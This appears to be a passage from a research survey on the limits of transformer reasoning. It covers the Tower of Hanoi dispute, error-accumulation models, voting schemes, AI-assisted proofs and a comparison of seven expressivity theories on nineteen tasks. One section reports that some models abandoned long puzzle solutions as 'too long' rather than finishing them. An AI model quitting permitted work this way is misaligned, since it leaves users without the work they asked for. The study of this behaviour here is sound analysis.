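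A poor starting point can also lead training to the wrong method. In a small example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" for both prompts and "2, 2" only for the prompt 1. Let p be the initial probability of writing a 1 at each step. An output with a 1 at a given step is accepted with probability p, and an output with a 2 there is accepted with probability (1 − p)/2. The first probability is larger only if p is above 1/3. If p is below 1/3, training settles on always writing 2s, which is right half the time, even though the model could write "1, 1", which is always right, from the start.

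This agrees with experiments by Yue and colleagues (2025), which Barzilai and colleagues cite. Training with rewards often improved a model's accuracy when it had few attempts at a problem, but the original model often did better with many attempts. Rewards may therefore have made the model more likely to use methods it already had, and less likely to try unusual ones. Barzilai and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that training cannot create or change a skill. Their model also gives every step its own adjustable probabilities, fixes the length of the chain and learns only from successes, whereas practical methods usually learn from failures as well.

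### Where real training departs from the theory

The sample-complexity results assume a learner that finds a generator fitting all the examples, but training does not always find one. For example, the networks that failed on eight-bit parity had ample data and could have represented the solution, so a shortage of examples does not explain their failure.

The theory of worked steps also assumes that every problem has one correct chain, produced by a generator in the class. But people solve the same problem in different ways, leave out steps and make mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues give theorem proving as an example where the theory would have to accept many valid outputs. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty extend their analysis to data that no member of the class fits perfectly, and to datasets where only some examples include steps.

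Finally, the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. The bound for a million written steps therefore applies only to a learner trained on chains of that length. Many of the failures researchers observe occur when a model is trained on short chains and tested on longer ones.

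## The Tower of Hanoi and claimed ceilings on large models

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with a simple solution that roughly doubles in length with every added disk, so it tests how long a model can follow a procedure without making a mistake. In 2025 it became the centre of a dispute about whether there is a ceiling on how well large language models can reason. A separate paper from that year claimed to derive such a ceiling from the amount of computation a transformer performs.

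### Three pegs and 2^n − 1 moves

The puzzle starts with n disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must bring them all to the third peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get on top of it. The number of moves M is therefore

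M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

No move requires a search. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. The number of the disk that moves at a given step is the position, counted from the right, of the last 1 in the step number written in binary. Step 6 is 110, whose last 1 is second from the right, so disk 2 moves. The pegs can also be calculated from the step number, using remainders after division by 3. All of these calculations are in TC0, so the upper bound on a single pass does not rule out a transformer that outputs any move directly.

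### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

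The models included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared Claude and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought, and allowed all four up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal.

On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, yet the first mistake came as early as move 4. The chains of thought grew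 longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

They also put an algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models have trouble carrying out the steps, not discovering them. The evidence is much weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm supplied tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

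### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a later version. They correctly noted that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, so the error does not affect their main result.

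Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, over the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped everything above 12 disks. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that the models stop early because the answer is getting long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

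In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models sort the failures into wrong solutions and responses that abandoned the task as too long. Abandoned tasks made up 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits two of the models in Apple's study, at least at the larger sizes, while most of the others usually tried and made mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, so their figures may omit some abandoned attempts. Further training on complete solutions without remarks about length reduced the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that models learn it in training.

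Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Such a program is enough for anyone who only wants the puzzle solved, but Shojaee and colleagues object that letting models use programs would reveal nothing about their ability to reason through the steps. Many textbooks include a short program for this puzzle, so writing one shows that a model knows the procedure, not that it can carry out 32,767 moves without error.

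### What small errors add up to

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake, it completes T moves with probability p^T. With p = 0.999, the chance of completing the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks is about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
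| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy drops abruptly as disks are added, even though the model does the same thing at every size. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning or never did. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat it as such evidence in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They expected reasoning to produce a gradual decline and pattern matching an abrupt one. But they define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a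 point. The results do show that models released in late 2025 still failed on large puzzles when they had to write out every step.

Independent errors do not explain everything. If errors were independent, a model that solved five disks 95% of the time would solve eight disks about 66% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from nearly perfect to zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the older GPT-4o on puzzles about rearranging objects. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30, instead of the 47% that independent errors would give. Random sampling of tokens does not explain these failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it failed at eight disks, but it solved 18% of those problems with sampling.

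A better explanation is that errors become more likely as the text gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. If the same few tokens keep recurring, these small errors push in the same direction and add up in proportion to the length c of the task. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, where the error can push towards wrong tokens in two independent directions, their formula becomes

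accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. If accuracy is 99.3% at 100 moves, it is 71% at 200 and 27% at 400. With independent errors, it would still be 97% at 400.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models the binary rule for choosing the disk. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. They conclude that the cause is accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning.

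The fit alone does not establish this, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and a version in which errors add up more slowly fit about as well. A multiplication experiment is more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with its place, was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The markers that help transformers simulate a computer on longer inputs work in a similar way, by giving attention a unique target.

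The error rate also depends on training, since the small transformer that solved Sudokus with regular summaries made fatal errors far less often than these large models.

### Checking and voting

The formula p^T assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a checker catches 99 out of 100 wrong moves and the model then tries again, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, and the chance of solving ten disks rises from 36% to 99%. In the Tower of Hanoi, the goal can also be reached from every legal position, so a model that makes a legal but useless move can still finish if it recognizes its current position.

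Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of a checker. They split the 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of all the others. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

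1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle is solved 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99, k = 3 solves it only 34% of the time, but k = 4 solves it 99% of the time. The k needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The system solved the puzzle without an error. It accepted an answer for each move once that answer led by three votes, and it threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted. Voting works only if errors are mostly independent, and one move took 18 rounds because the model kept getting it wrong. The experiment shows that accumulated error sets no fixed limit on the length of a task, provided something corrects the errors along the way. It doesn't show that a model can discover a long solution, because people supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and ordinary software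 passed the position from one call to the next.

### The argument from the cost of a single pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a ceiling on theoretical grounds. A transformer with vectors of length d needs about N² × d operations to process N tokens, regardless of their content. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems cannot be solved within a given amount of time but can be solved with more. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination. They add that one AI agent cannot check another's work on such tasks, because checking would also take too much computation.

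The conclusion holds for some problems if the model must answer after a single pass, although the TC0 bound limits that case much more strongly. But a model runs one pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when Llama-3.2-3B processed 17 tokens, or 6.4 billion per token. At that rate, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many, even if the model stores its earlier results instead of recomputing them. With a chain of polynomial length, a transformer can solve every problem in P.

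Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass still does the same amount of computation. But each instruction in an ordinary computer also does a fixed amount of computation, and the computer solves harder problems by executing more instructions. They also argue that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical point, since 20 disks would take about 10 million tokens, but it depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to write and is not a theorem about transformers.

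Their examples do not support the claim either. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain 2n² numbers. For n = 100, that is a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. Listing every string of k symbols does take exponential time, but only because the answer is exponentially long, which is true for any machine. To verify the shortest route through 20 cities, they assume that the checker must compare all of the roughly 6 × 10^16 possible routes, but a standard method from the 1960s needs only about 400 million steps.

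Most importantly, a model can call tools. If it writes a program and runs it, the number of operations in its own passes no longer limits the calculation. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with other software, can do more than one model alone. Most AI agents are such systems, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Mathematics now provides a much harder test than any puzzle. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and instead found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The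 Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

In September, OpenAI announced that its own model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that OpenAI also certified this proof in Lean. It also reports that the company denies an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that it started working on the problem after learning of his work with Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof. If each agent wrote ten tokens a second, together they ran about 32 billion forward passes, one per token.

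These results refute the claim that AI agents cannot carry out or verify any task that requires more computation than a single pass. They also show that collapsing accuracy on puzzles does not imply a general barrier to long reasoning. Inferring such a barrier goes beyond the evidence of Shojaee and colleagues, who acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. At 99.9% accuracy per line and with no corrections, the chance of getting 76,000 lines of Lean right would be about one in 10^33. A proof checker greatly improves these odds because it rejects faulty steps and lets the model try again.

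The proofs are much weaker evidence of how reliable a model is by itself, because they came from systems that included Lean and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Published successes also don't show how many attempts failed. A model that helped prove a famous theorem might still make a mistake if it had to write out 1,023 moves without a check.

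These results do not contradict the theorems about a single pass, such as the one on evaluating logical formulas, because none of the proofs came from a single pass. They are also consistent with the lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought, because the agents could write as much as they needed.

A change in architecture could make the single-pass bound less relevant. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth". If this means the model runs the same layers a variable number of times, the assumption of fixed depth fails, and the less restrictive bounds for looped transformers apply instead.

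## Seven theories tested on the same nineteen tasks

A theory that explains results on one task may not explain them on another. C-RASP predicts on which copying tasks transformers will generalise to longer strings, but it does not explain why training fails on parity at eight bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider linking formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. To test this link, Altabaa and colleagues, who also ran the eight-bit parity experiment, applied seven theories to the same nineteen tasks and checked the predictions against small networks and large language models.

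### How a theory becomes a prediction

The star-free theory, the only one of the seven not yet introduced, classifies a task as hard if its language is not star-free. A language is star-free if a formula about which symbols occur, and in what order, can define it without periodic counting such as "an even number of a's". The theory comes from *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023), which proved that transformers without positional encodings recognise exactly these languages if each head copies from a single earlier position.

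The other six theories classify a task as easy under these conditions:

- AC0 and TC0: the task belongs to the circuit class.
- C-RASP: a program without positional relations solves it.
- Massively parallel computation: machines with small memories need only a constant number of rounds.
- BAPO: a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and a fixed number of selected tokens are enough.
- Sensitivity: average sensitivity grows more slowly than the length of the input.

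Altabaa and colleagues proved the verdicts that nobody had already worked out. Sensitivity applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits, so it covers nine of the nineteen tasks.

Most of the tasks are familiar. In the indexing task, the network names the symbol at a given position. In the bracket tasks, it lists the symbols that may legally come next after each bracket. In k-step induction, it starts at the last symbol and takes k steps. In each step, it goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves one place to the right. In dbadca, the first step goes from the last a to the d after the earlier a, and the second goes from that d to b.

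### Three experiments

The theories concern a single pass, and Altabaa and colleagues tested them in three ways.

The in-distribution experiment used the same networks, input sizes and training sets as the parity runs, for 25 runs at each size. A task counts as easy if, at size 256, any run passes the same threshold of 90% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

The length experiment trained each network on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested it on inputs up to size 256, eight times the largest in training. Three network sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starts make 135 runs per task. A task counts as easy if at least one of the 135 networks passes the 90% mark at every test size.

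The third experiment used the five language models from the parity test (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with reasoning switched off and three solved examples in each prompt. A task counted as easy if at least one model passed at size 128.

The table shows ten of the nineteen tasks. TC0 and massively parallel computation share a column because their verdicts are identical on every task.

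| Task | Star-free | AC0 | TC0, parallel machines | C-RASP | BAPO | Small networks, same size | Small networks, longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hard | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| Parity | hard | hard | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Indexing | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy | easy | not compared | hard |
| Binary addition | hard | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
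| Brackets, at most four deep | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Brackets, any depth | hard | hard | easy | easy | hard | hard | easy | hard |
| One-step induction | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Two-step induction | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Finding a listed link | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard | easy |
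| Finding a path | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |

### The scores, and a simpler rule

Altabaa and colleagues counted how often each theory agreed with each experiment. The last row of the next table shows the score of a rule that calls every task hard. That row is not in their paper, but it follows from their results.

| Theory | Small networks, same size (19 tasks) | Small networks, longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
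|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Parallel machines | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

On the language models, the constant rule beats all seven theories, so these scores are no evidence for any of them. Among the theories that cover every task, only C-RASP beats the rule in both experiments on small networks. Sensitivity covers few tasks, but it also beats the rule on those, where the rule scores 4 of 9 and 2 of 6. TC0 does worse than the rule in all three experiments. It classifies every task as easy except the two path-finding tasks, so its ten correct verdicts are those two and the eight tasks that the networks learned.

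Simple agreement therefore favours theories that call few tasks easy. The two highest-scoring theories call the fewest tasks easy, seven for C-RASP and eight for star-free. (Altabaa and colleagues describe star-free as the most restrictive, but their table contradicts this.) C-RASP's score isn't only a result of calling few tasks easy, though. On inputs of the same size, six of its seven "easy" verdicts were right, although the networks learned only eight of the nineteen tasks. Yang, Veseli and colleagues also found that C-RASP predicted length generalisation on regular languages better than the older classes did. But a lead of five tasks, or three, is small when the nineteen include four kinds of bracket task and three kinds of induction.

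### Majority and the hard-attention theories

The star-free, AC0 and BAPO theories all treat attention as selecting a few tokens, which would leave a head unable to count. All three classify majority as hard, but small networks learned it at every size and generalized to inputs eight times as long as those in training. A different experiment is unlikely to support that classification, because softmax attention most naturally averages over all positions.

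Language models fail at majority when they have to answer immediately. Tomlinson and colleagues also found this with GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell quickly to chance as the lists grew. The failure is consistent with BAPO, which its inventors proposed specifically as a model of large language models. But the small networks show that attention can do the task, so the more likely cause is that ordinary text seldom requires an exact majority.

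### Retrieval and the size of C-RASP programs

C-RASP is the only theory that classifies one-step induction as hard. If a C-RASP program could do it, a C-RASP program could also tell whether a string of a's, b's and e's contains two b's with nothing but e's between them, which Huang and colleagues had already proved impossible. The proof converts such a string by putting a marker q before every a and b and doubling every e, so that beb becomes qbeeqb. At the second q, one step of induction goes back to the first q and returns the symbol after it, which is the last symbol before the second q that is not an e. For k steps, the proof needs an alphabet of at least k + 3 symbols. The experiments used four, so the proof covers one step but not the two- and three-step versions that the networks attempted.

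Small networks learned one-step induction, and in 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding they generalised to size 256. Altabaa and colleagues regard this as clear evidence against C-RASP, but the test strings weaken it. Each new symbol in them is equally likely to be any of the three that differ from the one before. A search back from the end therefore has a one-in-three chance of finding the symbol in question at each position from the second onwards. The last seven positions contain it in 91% of strings, and the last ten in 97%. A network that never looks further back passes the 90% mark at any length, and a C-RASP program with local relations could do the same. The successful networks had encodings based on relative distance, which fits this explanation.

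Another task gives a stronger argument against C-RASP as a model of attention. The network reads a list of keys with their values, then a query, and returns the value of the key that matches the query. Each key is a series of 20 signs, so there are 2^20 (about a million) possible keys, and each value is +1 or −1.

One softmax head solves this with vectors of length 22. Its score for a stored key is proportional to the number of signs that agree with the query minus the number that differ. With a suitable scale, each differing sign divides the key's weight by 60. The 20 keys that differ in one sign together have a third of the right key's weight, and all the wrong keys together have 39% of it. Because this is less than the right key's weight, the sign of the weighted average is the answer.

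As with copying, a C-RASP program can distinguish lists only by its counts. Each count is at most 2^20, so s counts have at most (2^20 + 1)^s combinations, while there are 2^(2^20) ways to assign the values. The program therefore needs at least 2^20/20 counts, or about 52,000. With keys of m signs, this minimum grows roughly as 2^m/m. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), the usual way of compiling a program into a transformer takes two vector entries per variable. That would mean vectors of more than 100,000 entries, though a cleverer encoding might need fewer.

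*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves that C-RASP and a kind of fixed-precision transformer are exactly equivalent, layer for layer, but the program can be exponentially larger than the transformer. The translation from transformer to program, which goes back to Yang and Chiang's *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), lists every query vector the network could form, and the key-value task is a case where this growth is unavoidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic, which defines exactly the star-free languages, can also be exponentially larger than an equivalent transformer.

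Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks on the key-value task with 4 to 64 keys. Networks with ordinary attention were perfect in every run, but those whose attention was fixed to a uniform average, as in C-RASP, fell to about 55% with 64 keys, where guessing gives 50%. The theorem does not explain this failure, since it requires only 11 counts for 64 keys, and even one count per key fits easily into the larger network's vectors of length 256. Training probably failed to find the solution. The extension C*-RASP repairs part of the gap in C-RASP itself by adding an operation for matching tokens, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that the idealised learner still generalises to longer inputs on any task with a C*-RASP program.

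### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

C-RASP classifies seven of the nineteen tasks as hard because it cannot retrieve by content. The networks learned two of the seven, indexing and one-step induction, so they can retrieve by content. Their failures on the other five must therefore have another cause, even though all five count as correct predictions for C-RASP.

Finding a listed link is the best-documented example. Networks trained only on the final answer did not learn to tell whether a list contained a particular one-way link, even when the list had only eight links. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the query in front of the list and labelled every link as matching or not. The networks then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, and one network generalised from 32 links to 256. The architecture could therefore do the task, but training needed more guidance.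 Because the experiment changed the order and the labels together, it is unclear which mattered more.

Other failures look similar. Networks that had to look up two or three bits and combine them with AND or OR succeeded only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but apparently would have gone further with more data. On addition, accuracy varied widely between runs and was still rising with more data. Parity is the clearest case, because the networks could not even fit their training examples.

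### Positional encodings

No encoding worked on every task in the length experiment. Sinusoidal encodings, which add fixed wave patterns to the input vectors, generalised on indexing when queries covered only the first twenty positions. Relative encodings generalised on one-step induction. Only networks without positional encodings succeeded on brackets of any depth. This makes sense because the C-RASP program for that task counts brackets and ignores position.

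*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) isolates one cause of failure on longer inputs. Two-layer networks were trained to output, at every position, the token a fixed number of places earlier. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, networks with rotary encoding were still perfect at 48 tokens, while those with a learned vector for each position fell to 37%. The latter remained accurate at the positions used in training but performed at chance on the rest.

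The seven theories mostly leave this out. Even the guarantees for C-RASP, as Kraus and colleagues describe them, do not cover most of the nine encodings in the length experiment. Some theorists have begun to address the problem. Jerad and colleagues built rotary encodings whose angles repeat, and found that networks using them generalised on languages that depend on periodic position. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) ranks tasks by a bound on the volume of weights that solve them exactly. As the ranking predicts, tiny networks trained on sequences of up to 51 symbols kept much of their accuracy on majority at lengths up to 511 but fell close to chance on indexing. The paper covers only three tasks, but expressivity results cannot provide this kind of explanation.

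### Language models, and what reasoning changed

The language models and the small networks failed on different tasks. Without reasoning, no language model solved majority or indexing at size 128, though the small networks learned both. The language models found listed links, which the small networks could not learn from answers alone.

Some of the difference comes from how the tasks were presented. In the indexing task, the small networks received each address as its own token, so training could link it directly to a position. The language models received a numeral and a row of letters and had to find, say, the 87th letter. In the bracket tasks at size 128, they had to return 257 lists of legal symbols without an error. The small networks also trained on thousands of examples of a single task, while the language models got three in the prompt.

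The exact form of the prompt also affects how large a task a model can handle. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that one frontier model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. The ranking of the models changed little between formats. Altabaa and colleagues used only one format for each task except addition, so their results are better evidence of how the models compare than of the size at which a task becomes hard.

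When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including finding paths, which every theory covering that task classifies as hard. This result is consistent with the theories, since a chain of thought takes many passes through the model. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, addition, and looking up three bits and combining them with AND. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failures on the bracket tasks to the answer format. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on how the numbers were laid out. Excluding those answers would raise accuracy at some sizes but would not change any verdict.

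### How much the grading rules decide

The 90% mark is much stricter for some tasks than for others. On a yes-or-no question where guessing gives 50%, a network passes if it answers 95% correctly. On brackets at size 256, it must get all 513 lists of legal symbols right in 90% of strings, which requires about 99.98% accuracy on each list. Two of C-RASP's three errors on longer inputs are bracket tasks with limited depth, so they may result from this strict mark as much as from any weakness of the theory.

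Judging a task by the best of many runs makes an "easy" verdict more likely, but the verdict can depend on chance. The parity of a few hidden bits counts as easy, although at most one run in 25 learned it at the larger sizes. If each run has a 4% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 25 succeeds, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the verdict. On the task with one type of bracket nested to any depth, only one run in 135 generalised. Had it failed, C-RASP's score on longer inputs would have been 12 instead of 13, and the constant rule's 11 instead of 10. Using the best run suits theories about what a transformer can do, but it gives little idea of what training usually produces.

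The cut-off at eight times the training length is also arbitrary. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that experiments only ever find partial length generalisation, and that accuracy falls once the inputs are long enough. The in-distribution experiment is even further from the theories, because it trains a new network for each size, whereas most of the theories concern one network that handles every size. For example, C-RASP classifies indexing as hard because the program has to grow with the input, but at size 256 the proof requires only 32 counts, and a network with vectors of length 256 has room for them.

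The last problem is that Altabaa and colleagues treat membership in TC0 as a prediction that a task is "easy", which doesn't follow from the theorem because TC0 is only an upper bound. They acknowledge this, and argue that a theory with only upper bounds is incomplete. That is fair, but it makes the scores hard to compare. A network may fail an "easy" task because it trained badly, whereas a network that solves a "hard" task is evidence against the theory. Counting only solved "hard" tasks as errors, in both experiments on small networks, star-free has three errors, and AC0, BAPO and C-RASP have two each. TC0, parallel machines and sensitivity have none, but between them they classify only three of the nineteen tasks as hard.
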